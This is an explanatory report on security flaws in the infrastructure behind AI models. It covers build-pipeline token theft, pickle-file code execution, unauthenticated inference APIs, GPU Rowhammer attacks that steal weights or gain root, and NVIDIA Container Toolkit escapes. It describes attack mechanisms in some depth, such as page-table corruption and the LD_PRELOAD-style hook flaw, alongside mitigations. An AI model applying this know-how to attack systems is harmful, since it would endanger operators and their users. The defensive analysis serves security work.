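# Security flaws in the GPUs, serving APIs and build pipelines behind AI models

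## How an AI model gets from source code to users, and where an attacker can enter

AI infrastructure is the hardware and software that organisations use to train AI models, run them and deliver them to users. It includes graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computing, as well as the servers that answer users' requests and the automated systems that build and publish the software. Most of this is ordinary computing equipment with ordinary security flaws, which an attacker can exploit without tricking the model. The machines hold less ordinary data, including the model's weights (the numbers learned in training, which make up the model), whatever users have typed or uploaded, and passwords to many other systems.

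Suppose a small company sells a service that summarises legal contracts. The company took an open model from Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, trained it further on contracts, and now runs it on rented GPUs. It also publishes a Python library that lets customers call the service from their own programs. One morning a developer fixes a bug, and that afternoon a customer uploads a contract and gets a summary from the new version.

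### From the code change to a published package

The developer proposes the fix on GitHub, the site where the company keeps its source code. The proposal (a "pull request") starts a workflow, a scripted job that tests the code. Once the team accepts the change, another workflow builds and publishes the result. Together, these steps form a CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery) pipeline. GitHub says that in its own version, GitHub Actions, the workflow is a file in the same repository as the code, and each step either runs a script or calls an "action", a reusable piece that somebody else may have written. The company therefore trusts everyone who can edit the repository and whoever wrote the actions it uses. In March 2025, for example, an attacker tampered with tj-actions/changed-files, a popular third-party action (*Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows*,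 2026).

 The altered code then ran inside the workflows of projects that relied on it.

A workflow runs on a runner, a machine that GitHub or the company supplies. During the job, the runner holds tokens, secret strings that let a program act with someone's permissions. GitHub creates one token for each job, which works only in a single repository and expires when the job ends. The company adds others for publishing packages or reaching its cloud account. According to GitHub's *Compromised runners*, an attacker who can run commands on the runner can collect the tokens that the workflow uses and send them to an outside server. If the job's own token has write permission, the attacker can also change the repository, including its releases. The token's short lifetime gives limited protection, because a script can use a stolen token in a fraction of a second.

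An outsider can get that far because testing a proposed change often means running a stranger's code. GitHub's main safeguard is to give read-only permissions and no secrets to workflows triggered by a pull request from an outsider's copy of the repository. Workflows triggered by other events, such as a comment on an issue, can have both write permission and secrets. A team that chooses its trigger carelessly may therefore process an outsider's input on the same machine as its publishing tokens.

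The finished library goes to PyPI, the public registry from which people install Python packages. Customers who install it trust whoever holds the company's publishing token. If an ordinary PyPI token is stolen, it works until somebody notices and revokes it. PyPI also offers "trusted publishing", in which the registry checks that an upload request comes from a particular workflow and then issues a token that lasts 15 minutes. This leaves no long-lived token to steal, but it does little against malicious code already running inside the approved workflow, because that code can also request a token. A malicious version that reaches the registry creates a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software or services they trust. The company can also be a victim, since its own build installs other people's packages.

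### From the container image to the user's answer

The pipeline also produces a container image, a packaged copy of the serving program with everything it needs to run. A machine starts containers from such images, and each container is isolated from the others but shares the host's operating system kernel. Few teams build an image from scratch, and ours adds its own packages to a base image that NVIDIA publishes with its GPU software already installed. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) points out that no single file lists everything in the finished image. Anyone with a token that can overwrite the stored image can replace the program that will run beside the weights.

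The image then goes to a GPU cluster, where scheduling software places it on a machine. On rented hardware, other customers (tenants) may have containers on the same machine, so the company relies on the container boundary and the GPU driver underneath it to keep them separate. An intruder who crosses that boundary can reach the host and, from there, the other tenants.

Large models often run across several machines that constantly exchange data. The *Security* page for vLLM, an open-source inference server, describes all such traffic as insecure by default. This traffic relies partly on the distributed-computing features of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, which send messages unencrypted and accept connections from anywhere without checks. vLLM's developers expect the operator to keep these machines on an isolated network.

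An inference server is the program that loads the weights and answers requests over the network. It offers an API (application programming interface), the set of requests it accepts from other programs. Prompts, answers and weights all pass through its memory, so an attacker who controls it can read or alter any of them. vLLM, an inference server, lets the operator require a key, but the key protects only API addresses that begin with "/v1". Requests to other addresses can run the model, or pause it for everybody, without a key. vLLM's developers recommend placing another server in front of it to block all requests except those on an approved list.

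Many operators leave out such protection. Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026), in *InferD*, trace the problem to serving software whose designers assume a trusted network and leave isolation to the operator. They cite a survey of 320,102 publicly reachable language-model services that found authentication and encryption widely missing. The survey did not count break-ins. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Securing the AI Agent*, write that attackers could use expensive GPUs for free, steal or poison models and, with some workflow tools, run arbitrary code on the host.

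The API gateway sits in front of the server, where it checks customers' keys and routes their requests. If it also forwards requests to outside model providers, it holds the keys to those accounts too. Yang and colleagues note that malicious code in a gateway library sits in the path of every request. In 2026, attackers got such code into LiteLLM, an open-source gateway. Someone who can edit a gateway's routing rules could also send customers to a different model without changing the company's own weights.

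### Why loading a pickle file can run code

Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving an object, such as a trained model, and restoring it later, appears at several points on this path. A pickle file contains a small program, and loading the file runs that program.

*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains how loading a file in Python's pickle format can run an attacker's code. Python contains a simple virtual machine that reads the file's instructions in order. Some instructions create plain values such as numbers. Others import a named Python function and call it with arguments that the file supplies. This feature exists because rebuilding a complicated object may require a function call. Python records the function's name and arguments when it saves the object, and makes the call when it loads the file. An attacker can write a file that names a different function, such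 as one that passes commands to the operating system. The file need not contain the function's code, because the function is already on the victim's machine. The call happens during loading, before the receiving program has an object to inspect.

Python's developers warn in the documentation for *pickle* that users should never load data that could have come from an untrusted source. They contrast pickle with JSON, a text format for plain data, where loading an untrusted file does not in itself let the sender run code. If a server loads any pickle message it receives over a network, an outsider can run code of their choice on the machine, which is called remote code execution.

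Pickle has nonetheless remained common. Kellas and colleagues found pickle models in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025. According to *PickleFuzzer* (Applegate and Kellas, 2026), repositories containing such models had 2.1 billion downloads a month, up from 500 million two years earlier. The 2.1 billion figure somewhat overstates the danger, because about 1.7 billion of those downloads were from repositories that also offered the model in SafeTensors, a format that stores only the weights, and a download does not show which copy the user loaded. Repositories with only pickle models still accounted for more than 400 million downloads a month.

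By default, PyTorch now uses a restricted loader that permits only a short list of functions. But Kellas and colleagues found that 15.4% of 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories contained a model that this loader would refuse. Some libraries switch the restriction off so that their models will load. Users then depend on scanners that look for suspicious function calls. Applegate and Kellas found four discrepancies between Python's pickle-reading modules that could let a malicious file past such scanners.

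An attacker can also get a malicious file loaded without relying on the operator to download it carelessly. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in LLaMA-Factory, a popular tool for further training of models. A user of its web interface could give the location of an adapter (a small set of additional weights), and the tool would load whatever pickle data it found there. The team then found the same pattern in ms-swift, another training tool, which passed the location through a command instead of a direct function call. Among the 232 public vulnerabilities with enough detail to compare, they counted nine of this model-loading type in five projects.

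### Four layers and the parts they share

The contract company's path covers only part of what goes into a model. Cesarano and Monperrus divide the AI software supply chain into four layers. Data acquisition collects, cleans and labels the data. Model training turns the data into weights. Integration and inference combines the weights with prompts, search tools and filters, and serves the result to users. The last layer, which they call the cross-cutting substrate, consists of the containers, build pipelines, monitoring, operating system and GPU drivers that the other three run on.

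They single out the substrate because every other layer depends on its components. When NVIDIA updates a base image, the software environment changes for the training jobs and serving machines that build on it. A build pipeline affects even more. One CI/CD system may build the container images, publish the Python packages, export the trained weights and deploy the serving configuration, and it holds access tokens for all of these destinations. An attacker who controls it can affect data processing, training and serving at once, without touching any AI-specific component.

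A provenance attestation is a signed statement of which source code and build process produced a file. It offers limited help if an attacker has taken over the legitimate build process, because the malicious file can then carry a valid signature. With conventional software, an outside party can sometimes rebuild the program from source and compare the two copies. This check does not work for trained weights, because two runs of the same training procedure produce different numbers.

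To estimate the scale, Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a reference system from 48 open-source projects with documented production use. These projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, which expand to 11,508 packages when their own dependencies are included. The total is about 392 million lines of code, with nearly four lines in dependencies for every line in the chosen projects. No company runs exactly this stack, and a declared dependency does not prove that an attack could spread through it. Still, with this much code, it is unlikely that any operator has reviewed more than a small fraction of what it runs.

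### What a system-wide compromise gives the attacker

A compromise is system-wide when a flaw in one component gives an attacker power over the whole service, or over people beyond it. The attacker could steal weights or user data, so the contract company could lose both its model and its customers' documents. The attacker could also alter outputs, so that the service keeps running but its summaries are wrong in ways the attacker chose. This may go unnoticed for a long time because, as Cesarano and Monperrus observe, AI systems tend to degrade without raising an error.

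Control of the host gives an attacker broader access. An attacker who enters with the limited rights of one container may gain greater ones, up to full control of the machine (root), through privilege escalation. From there, the attacker may reach other tenants and other machines on the network. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, the cloud security company's 2025 report on flaws in one inference server, lists model theft, data breach, manipulated responses and a foothold for further attacks as possible results of a single takeover.

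The remaining harm falls on people outside the company. If the attacker publishes a malicious version of the company's library, every customer who installs it runs the attacker's code, perhaps on machines that hold valuable tokens of their own. The attacker can use those tokens to get into another organisation's pipeline. The number of victims depends on how many people install the library and has little to do with the company's size.

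### Flaws, demonstrations and real attacks

Reports about these systems often use the same alarming words for vulnerabilities, laboratory demonstrations and real attacks. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit. Many vulnerabilities receive a CVE, a public identifier for a known software vulnerability, but a CVE doesn't mean that anyone has exploited it. A laboratory demonstration shows that an attack works under stated conditions. Examples include research on flipping bits in GPU memory and the work on Triton that Wiz reported to NVIDIA in May 2025 and published in August, on the day NVIDIA released the patches. In a real attack, someone acts against a system in use without the owner's permission.

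The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) draws a similar line for its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* excludes scanning, security research and proof-of-concept code from active exploitation, but includes attempts, even failed ones. Hammouchi and Lenzini ran a decoy that imitated AI services, and three sources sent it code designed to harvest cloud credentials, which the decoy did not execute. By CISA's definition this was attempted exploitation. It is good evidence that attackers are looking for such servers, but it does not show how often they succeed.

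Software may have been attacked even if it is absent from the catalogue, because CISA lists a vulnerability only if it has a CVE, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy. A break-in that uses a stolen publishing token may involve no catalogued software flaw, but it can still put malicious code on the machines of everyone who installs the affected package.

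## GPU memory: from one flipped bit to control of the machine

When several customers share a GPU, its driver decides which parts of the memory each customer's program can reach. Rowhammer gets around the driver by exploiting a weakness in the memory chips. A program reads its own memory so rapidly that it flips bits in nearby memory belonging to someone else. Researchers have attacked ordinary computer memory this way for more than a decade. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) described the first such attack on a separate graphics card, the NVIDIA RTX A6000, which is common in workstations and also available in the cloud. By August 2026 the same University of Toronto group could use such flips to take over the host computer, even with NVIDIA's main recommended protection switched on. All of these attacks were laboratory demonstrations on machines that the researchers owned or rented.

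### How reading one row disturbs its neighbours

GPU memory is a form of DRAM, which stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell. The cells sit in rows, and tens of thousands of rows make up a bank. The chip has to activate a whole row to read any part of it, and each activation slightly disturbs the cells in nearby rows. After enough activations, a neighbouring bit flips from 1 to 0 or from 0 to 1. On the A6000, Lin and colleagues needed at least 12,300 activations of one row to flip a bit near it.

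The attacker has little time to do this. Memory cells leak charge even without an attack, so the memory controller regularly refreshes every row, restoring its charge. In GDDR6, the type of memory on the A6000, it refreshes each row at least every 32 milliseconds, and the attacker has to fit all the activations between two refreshes of the victim row.

The chips also have a defence called Target Row Refresh (TRR), which keeps a short list of heavily accessed rows and refreshes their neighbours early. Attackers on CPUs had learned to fill this list with decoy rows, which they hammer only to push the important row off it. The same trick worked on the GPU. Patterns of 16 or fewer rows never flipped a bit, while patterns of 17 or more flipped bits consistently, which suggests that the list holds 16 rows per bank.

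Hammering fast enough was harder than on a CPU. Fetching data from GPU memory takes about 300 nanoseconds, around four times as long as from CPU memory, and repeated reads normally come from a cache instead of the memory chips. The team bypassed the caches and hammered with many threads at once, timing the accesses to match the refresh commands. Even so, with 24 rows taking equal turns, each row got only about 16,000 activations per refresh period. This was barely above the minimum for a flip, so the attack produced only eight flips in four banks.

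### What one flipped bit does to a model

A few bit flips were enough to ruin an image classifier. The team assumed that the attacker and the victim take turns on the same GPU, with error-correcting code (ECC) off. ECC would have stopped this attack because it stores extra check bits with the data, which let the memory controller repair a single flipped bit.

The attacker first finds a weak cell in their own memory, then releases the block that contains it. The memory manager in the experiment immediately gives a released block to the next program that requests one. The victim's weights therefore end up on the weak cell, while the attacker still holds the rows beside it and can hammer them.

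The damage depends on which bit of the weight flips. A 16-bit weight has one sign bit, five exponent bits and ten fraction bits. If E is the exponent bits read as a whole number, the size of the weight is (1 + fraction) × 2^(E − 15). Flipping the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 adds 16 to E, which multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536. A weight of 0.05 equals 1.6 × 2^(−5), so E is 10. After the flip, E is 26 and the weight is 1.6 × 2^11, or about 3,277. A weight that large overwhelms whatever the rest of the network computes. Every ordinary weight smaller than 2 has a 0 in that position, so an attacker has many weights to target.

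Lin and colleagues tried this on five well-known image classifiers, making 50 attempts per model and moving the weak cell to a different weight each time. Two of the four flips they tested fell on the top exponent bit. The models started with accuracies between 57% and 80%, and with either of these flips, the worst attempt reduced every model to about 0.1% or less. Random guessing would score 0.1%, because the test has 1,000 categories. Eight attempts were enough to destroy more than 99% of the models' accuracy on average. The other two flips fell on fraction bits and changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. None of the flips fell on the top exponent bit of a 32-bit weight, so models stored in that format suffered no serious damage.

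This is fairly crude sabotage. The attacker cannot read anything, and an operator who compares the weights with a known-good copy will find the change.

### From a page table entry to all of the GPU's memory

*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of flip on a much more valuable target, the GPU's page tables. Programs refer to memory by virtual addresses, which the hardware translates into physical locations using page tables. Each entry gives the location of one block of memory, called a page. A program normally can't read or change its own page tables, so it can only reach the pages that the driver has assigned to it.

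NVIDIA's GPUs keep these page tables in the same memory chips as all users' data. If a bit flip changes the location in one of the attacker's entries, the attacker's next read through that entry goes to a different page. The attacker hopes that page contains another of their own page tables. They could then write any location into that table, and read or alter the data stored there.

Getting to that point takes three steps.

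1. The attacker gets the driver to put a page table on a weak cell. The driver initially keeps page tables in a region away from user data, but once that region is full it takes the next one from the same pool as user data. The attacker therefore fills the first region and leaves the weak block free at the moment when the driver needs a new one. Filling a region in the obvious way would take about 256 GB of data on a card with 48 GB, and the team found a way to do it with 1 GB. They could tell when the driver had created a new region because, on a full GPU, this pushes other data out to the CPU's memory and causes a measurable delay.
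2. The attacker hammers the neighbouring rows until the entry changes. To find out where it now points, they read through their own pages, each of which they have numbered beforehand, and look for one that is out of order. Sometimes the entry points to memory that they do not control. In that case they rearrange their pages and try again, usually succeeding within two or three attempts.
3. The attacker releases the page to which the corrupted entry points, and repeats the first step so that the driver puts a second page table there. They can now edit this second table through the corrupted entry, and so reach any location in the GPU's memory.

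Most of the time goes into finding a suitable flip beforehand, because the flip has to change the right part of an entry. In six banks of the A6000, 21 hours of preparation and hammering produced 34 flips, nine of which were usable. The three steps then took 17 seconds on average.

With this access, the team copied the weights of language models that another process was running on the same GPU. A full copy of about 16 GB took a minute and a half. The team compared simple statistics for each layer with those of known models, and could identify which of four model families a copy came from, even if the model had been trained further. They did not try to run the stolen models. A complete copy of the weights would be the more serious loss for the contract company.

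Encryption keys were harder to steal. The team targeted an NVIDIA library for encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The secret key stayed in GPU memory for only about 0.6 milliseconds, but reading all of that memory takes more than ten seconds. So the team worked out in advance which pages were likely to hold the key, read one as soon as the victim started, and recovered the full key in 44 of 1,000 attempts. That 4.4% success rate is enough if the victim keeps making new connections and the attacker can wait.

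They also found a less obvious way to sabotage a model, by changing the code it runs instead of its weights. Many AI programs do their matrix arithmetic with cuBLAS, an NVIDIA library whose code sits in GPU memory while the model runs. That code contained 5,436 branches, points at which a program can jump to a different instruction. Changing branches at random for 24 hours achieved nothing. A systematic search, which first discarded code that the models did not depend on, took less than two hours to find one branch that would sabotage them. Disabling it cut the accuracy of all five image classifiers to about 0.1%, which the paper rounds to 0%. Running time changed by less than 7%, and the models still returned valid-looking categories. Checking the weights would not reveal the attack. The operator would notice the bad answers but might not know the cause.

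### From the GPU to root on the host

A GPU can also read and write the CPU's memory directly. Each page table entry has a field that determines whether it refers to the GPU's memory or the CPU's, so an attacker who can edit entries can point one at the CPU's memory. Which parts of it they can reach depends on the IOMMU (input-output memory management unit), hardware that limits each device to the CPU memory the operating system has assigned to it.

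With the IOMMU off, the GPU can reach all of the CPU's memory. Two attacks from other teams, GDDRHammer and GeForge, use this to give an ordinary user full control of the computer. To translate an address, the GPU looks up page directories, which each give the location of the next table, and then the page table itself. The main difference between the attacks is that GDDRHammer flips a bit in the last-level page table, whereas GeForge corrupts the directory just above it. According to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026), GeForge produced 1,171 flips on an RTX 3060, a consumer card, and 202 on the A6000. GDDRHammer hammers the rows on both sides of its target and produced far more flips on the A6000, about 95 per bank compared with GeForge's 2.2. The IOMMU would block both attacks, but according to Schneier on Security it is off in default BIOS settings, so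 many machines probably run without it.

GPUBreach reaches the host even when the IOMMU is on. The IOMMU keeps the GPU inside its assigned memory, but that memory includes buffers that the GPU shares with its driver, which runs on the CPU with full privileges. A small management processor on the GPU writes messages for the driver to one of these buffers. Each message includes its length, and the driver copies that many entries into a space with room for 16 without checking that they fit.

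An attacker who controls the GPU's memory can replace a message with one whose stated length is too large. The excess overwrites the driver's control data, including an address that the driver will write to later. By changing that address, the attacker makes the driver write a value of their choice anywhere in the operating system's kernel. They then gain root access by changing the record of their own process's permissions.

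Lin and colleagues assume that the attacker has already learned where things are in kernel memory through some other leak, which earlier research has shown to be possible. The attack also leaves the GPU unusable until someone resets it. The conference reviewers pointed out that the team had shown the whole chain, from real flips to root, on only one card. On two others, a laptop RTX 3080 and an L4 server card, the team could test only the driver part, with simulated flips. That part exploits an ordinary software bug, which NVIDIA could fix by having the driver check the values it reads. The team found similar checks missing in dozens of places in the driver, so patching one message queue would probably not be enough.

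### Uneven hammering and many more flips

Up to this point, turning on ECC stopped every published GPU attack, because the attacks caused too few flips for two to fall close together. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) found that there were so few because earlier attacks hammered each decoy as often as the row next to the target, so most of the hammering went to decoys. The best CPU attacks hammer the important rows much harder than the decoys. This had not worked on GPUs, and the team found two reasons.

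GPU threads run in groups of 32, called warps. If one warp requests the same row several times, the memory controller merges the requests into a single activation. Requests stay separate if they come from different warps and target different parts of the row. The team thinks merging is why GeForge, which also tried an uneven pattern, got so few flips.

The other reason was timing. The memory controller issues a refresh command roughly every 1.9 microseconds, and earlier work had assumed that TRR could act at each one. By varying the length of their patterns and watching when a known flip disappeared, the team worked out that TRR probably acts only about once every 72 refresh intervals. Their final pattern lasts six intervals, with a total of 40 activations of the important rows in the first five and only decoys in the last. The important rows get up to 110,000 activations per refresh period,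 about nine times the lowest number that flips a bit.

The old pattern produced 22 bit flips in four banks of the A6000, and the new one produced 57,247, with 24 hours of hammering on each bank. The table shows results for all four cards on which GPUThor worked. ECC was off throughout. Double and triple flips are two or three flips within the same 16 bytes.

| Card | Flips per GB | Exploit time with GPUHammer's pattern (minutes) | Exploit time with GPUThor's pattern (minutes) | Double flips in four banks | Triple flips in four banks |
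|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| RTX A4000 | 72,768 | 414.0 | 1.2 | 13 | 0 |
| RTX A4500 | 75,024 | 246.6 | 1.2 | 15 | 0 |
| RTX A5000 | 377,552 | 6.9 | 0.6 | 306 | 2 |
| RTX A6000 | 114,488 | 1,313.9 | 1.1 | 53 | 0 |

The exploit times are for a GPUBreach-style attack and include the search for a usable bit flip, which accounts for almost all of the difference. On the A6000, the search time fell from more than 20 hours to about 20 seconds. An attacker no longer has to occupy the card for most of a day and can finish before anyone checks the monitoring data.

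The A5000 stands out because even the old pattern succeeded on it within seven minutes. With GPUThor, its flip rate is close to the 550,000 flips per GB that the best CPU attack achieved on DDR4, an older type of computer memory. The team tested only one card of each model, so some of these differences may be between individual cards rather than models.

### What happens with ECC on

On these cards, ECC adds one check byte to every 16 bytes of data, enough to correct one flipped bit and detect two. Three flipped bits can produce the same check result as a single flip somewhere else. The memory controller then flips a healthy bit by mistake, leaving four wrong bits, and the program continues with the wrong data. Engineers call this silent data corruption.

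The 387 double flips and two triple flips in the table come from cards with ECC off, so they only indicate how often ECC would have failed. To record actual failures, the team ran a separate campaign with ECC on. They could do this only on the A6000, which they owned, because the cloud provider that rented them the other three cards gave them no way to turn ECC on. In four banks, they got 94 errors that ECC detected but couldn't correct, and one silent corruption.

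Press reports have mixed up these campaigns. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* wrongly presents the figures of 387 and two as results with ECC on. It also reports that the attack reached root on all four cards with ECC on, but the team showed this only on the A6000. It gives the rate of forced resets as one every two hours, but the measured rate was about one an hour.

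An attacker who only wants to cause disruption can use an uncorrectable error. On these cards it stops every program on the GPU, including other customers', until someone resets it. The 94 errors in four banks amount to 23.5 per day of hammering, or one every 1.02 hours. Lin and colleagues assume a cloud machine takes 0.3 hours on average to recover, a figure from an earlier study of data-centre GPUs. With 1.02 hours of hammering followed by 0.3 hours of repair, the machine is down for 0.3 / 1.32 of the time, or 22.7%, which is about five and a half hours a day. The team estimates one error every 20 minutes for the A5000, which by the same calculation would be down nearly half the time, though nobody has tested this.

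Repeated errors can also get a card replaced. Each memory bank has eight spare rows, and after each error the GPU permanently replaces the affected row with a spare. The ninth error in a bank sets a flag that makes the card eligible for return to NVIDIA as defective. The A6000 reached that point within 18 hours. The team suggests that dishonest owners could use this to get free replacements.

Taking over the machine is harder with ECC on, but the team did it in two ways. One uses the uncorrectable errors. After such an error, the driver takes about ten milliseconds to shut everything down, during which programs on the GPU can still use the corrupted data. If the attacker has already placed a page table where the corrupted entry will point, they can reach the CPU's memory and gain root access in less than one millisecond. Of the 94 errors, 26 were suitable. The longer route through the driver's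 message queue is hard to fit into ten milliseconds, so the team demonstrated this method only with the IOMMU off.

The silent corruption has no such time limit, because it doesn't stop any program. The team could therefore use the full GPUBreach attack, and they got root with both ECC and the IOMMU on. This is the most worrying result in the paper. It shows that the two protections can fail even when used together, although the evidence is a single corruption in one A6000. How often they would fail on other cards is unknown, but the two triple flips on the A5000 suggest that the A6000 was not an isolated case.

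Preparation also took much longer. Simply hammering until something breaks causes errors that retire the rows the attacker needs, so the team increased the hammering gradually and located the bits of each double or triple flip one at a time. This took about four days, which gives an alert administrator a reasonable chance to notice. The attack itself then took under two minutes. With ECC off, the whole process took 1.1 minutes. The team also assumed that nobody else was using the GPU, which makes it easier to predict where data will be.

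### Which machines are at risk

All of these attacks require the attacker to run their own code on the GPU. A person who can only send prompts to a model cannot do this. Customers who rent time on a shared card are allowed to, and a malicious package installed on a workstation can too. Stealing another customer's data requires a shared GPU, but becoming root also works on a machine with a single user. On a shared host, an attacker might also find a flaw in the container software and escape the container with far less effort.

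NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature gives each customer a separate part of the GPU's memory, and its confidential computing mode assigns whole GPUs to one customer. Lin and colleagues expected both to prevent one customer from flipping bits in another's data, because the two customers' data never share a memory bank. GPUBreach did not test whether either would also stop an attack on the page tables, and that question remains open.

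Whether these attacks work depends heavily on the type of card. GPUThor produced no flips on the RTX 4090, which uses GDDR6X memory, or on several newer cards with GDDR6, including the L4 and L40. It also failed on the A30, which uses HBM (high-bandwidth memory), the stacked memory found in data-centre GPUs such as the A100 and H100. GPUHammer had already failed on an A100. None of these papers shows a flip on the kind of GPU used to train the largest models. The A10 and a laptop RTX 3080 also showed no flips, even though they use GDDR6 and belong to the same chip generation as the four vulnerable cards.

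These negative results may mean that the other cards are immune, or only that they need a different pattern. The team tried the new patterns on only 1 GB of memory on each card, and had designed them around the TRR defence on the four vulnerable cards. A test of the A6000 with the old pattern alone would have missed more than 99.9% of its weak cells. Lin and colleagues also cite earlier tests in which other researchers, using special equipment, flipped bits in HBM2 chips after about 20,000 activations.

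The Toronto group gives further reasons for concern about newer hardware. Part of the attack, the trick that keeps repeated requests separate, also works on the L4 and the A30. HBM3 and GDDR7 chips have built-in ECC that hides single flips, but researchers have flipped several bits at once in DDR5 computer memory with similar protection. The A100 and later server cards can confine an error to the program that triggered it, which limits the disruption to other customers. Their ECC is no stronger, though, so a triple flip could still pass as a correctable error. Some Blackwell cards, NVIDIA's generation after the H100, can replace a larger section of faulty memory, which the team thinks would slow an attacker but not stop them. All of these risks depend on somebody first producing flips on these cards. The Next Web repeats a report that the attack can still reach root on the A100, but without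 flips on that card the claim remains hypothetical.

### What NVIDIA recommends, and what it costs

NVIDIA published its first notice on 9 July 2025, acknowledging the attack on an A6000 without ECC. The wording appears in *Nvidia warns its GPUs*, a mailing-list post from IUCC, the computing centre of Israel's universities. The main advice was to turn on ECC, according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs*. That advice remained sound through GPUBreach.

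The second notice came out on 21 August 2026, four days before the GPUThor paper. OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for researchers, summarised it for the administrators of its member sites. NVIDIA now recommends using ECC and the IOMMU together, watching for memory errors and unexpected resets, and reviewing who shares each GPU. It recommends its data-centre products for situations that need more assurance. The problem has no CVE, so an organisation that tracks its risks only by CVE number could miss it. A driver update alone will not fully fix it.

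According to OSG, NVIDIA advises that a properly configured IOMMU can "block or substantially limit" the route to the host. The published results support "substantially limit" but not "block". With ECC on, the IOMMU blocks the method that uses uncorrectable errors, which were by far the more common kind, but it did not block the method that uses silent corruption. Turning on both ECC and the IOMMU is still worthwhile, because the attacker then needs a rare triple flip in the right place.

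Days of hammering with ECC on produce many corrected errors, and an administrator who sees the count jump has good reason to suspect an attack. However, GPUThor reports that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then largely stops rising. Silent corruption also does not cause the GPU to retire a row, so it does not appear in the record of retired rows.

A more complete fix would have to come from the manufacturers. The driver could keep page tables permanently away from user data, which would make them much harder to hammer, and it could check everything it reads from the GPU. Future memory chips could count the activations of every row and refresh its neighbours before their bits flip. Stronger ECC is also possible, but it would use more memory and bandwidth.

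The current kind of ECC already uses 6.25% of the memory on an A6000, or 3 GB out of 48. Lin and colleagues found that it slowed machine-learning tasks by 3% to 10% and reduced memory bandwidth by up to 12%. Companies that rent out GPUs by the hour therefore have a reason to leave it off. GPUBreach reports that two cloud providers did so by default on A6000 and A4000 machines, and customers can't always choose the setting. A company that rents such a card should ask the provider about ECC before loading its model weights.

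## NVIDIA Container Toolkit: leaving a customer's container on a shared GPU server

Escaping from a container can be much easier than a Rowhammer attack, which needs a vulnerable card and, with error correction on, days of preparation. In July 2025, Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* described a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, the standard software for giving containers access to NVIDIA GPUs. The flaw let a customer become root on an unpatched GPU server by running a malicious container image, which could be defined in three lines. Researchers have found similar flaws in the toolkit before and since.

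### How a container gets access to a GPU

The host's kernel gives each container its own file system, which comes from the image, and hides the host's files and devices, so a new container cannot use a GPU. To use one, it needs the host's device files for the GPU and libraries that work with the host's GPU driver.

The toolkit adds these automatically. Wiz explains that when a user starts a container with Docker, a common program for running containers, the toolkit adds a setup step called a hook. Another program, runc, builds the container and runs the hook partway through. The hook runs on the host with high privileges because an ordinary process is not allowed to attach the host's files and devices to a container. Once the hook finishes, runc applies the remaining security restrictions and starts the customer's program.

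The hook has privileges on the host and works on files the customer supplied before all of the container's restrictions are in force. A mistake in how it handles those files can give the customer control of the machine.

### The setting that a privileged step inherited

An image contains settings as well as files. Many of these settings are environment variables, named values that programs read when they start. The customer who builds the image chooses these values, which is harmless as long as the values affect only programs inside the container.

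In CVE-2025-23266, the image's environment variables also affected a hook. Under the industry standard for containers, "prestart" hooks run in a clean environment, but "createContainer" hooks inherit the image's environment variables unless the developer prevents it. NVIDIA had used a createContainer hook to handle different versions of CUDA, its platform for GPU programs, and had not blocked the variables.

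Linux has a standard variable that makes a program load an extra library of code as it starts. An attacker could put a malicious library in an image and set this variable to point to it. When the host started the container, the hook inherited the variable and loaded the library, which it could find because it was working from the container's file system. The library's code then ran as root on the host, before the customer's program had started. In Wiz's demonstration, the library wrote a file on the host showing which user it was running as.

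This attack does not depend on timing or GPU model. Wiz showed it at the Pwn2Own hacking competition in Berlin in May 2025 and won $30,000, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Nvidia Toolkit Flaw Exposes AI Cloud Services to Hacking*.

NVIDIA rated the flaw's severity 9.0 out of 10. Its entry in the public vulnerability database, MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), lists toolkit versions up to 1.17.7 and GPU Operator versions up to 25.3.0 as affected. The GPU Operator installs the toolkit across a cluster. The Hacker News (2025) gives the fixed versions as 1.17.8 and 25.3.1. Wiz's page also lists GPU Operator 25.3.1 as vulnerable, probably by mistake, since its workaround instructions are for versions before 25.3.1. Administrators who could not update immediately could turn off the hook.

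The Hacker News also reports Wiz's estimate that the flaw affected 37% of cloud environments. This measures how widespread the vulnerable software was, but the danger depends heavily on how many of those environments let strangers supply images, which the estimate does not show. CISA's assessment, added to the database entry the day after publication, recorded no exploitation.

### The 2024 escape and its incomplete fix

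A year earlier, Wiz had found another way out of the container, CVE-2024-0132. It was a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, caused by a gap between when the toolkit checked a file's location and when it used the file.

The toolkit looked for CUDA compatibility libraries in one of the container's folders and mounted each one in a second folder in the same container. It did this from the host, so it had to make sure that no path led outside the container. It checked all the paths before mounting the files one at a time.

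An attacker could use the first attachment to change what the toolkit found at the second path. The malicious image had a directory where the toolkit expected a file, and attaching this directory replaced the contents of the folder that the toolkit was working through. The second path had led to an ordinary file during the check, but it now led to a symbolic link pointing to the top of the host's file system. The toolkit followed the link, and all of the host's files appeared inside the container.

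The container could only read these files, but one of them was a socket, a channel that programs use to send commands to Docker. Linux lets a process send messages through a socket even if the surrounding file system is read-only, so the attacker could tell Docker to start a second container with full privileges over the host.

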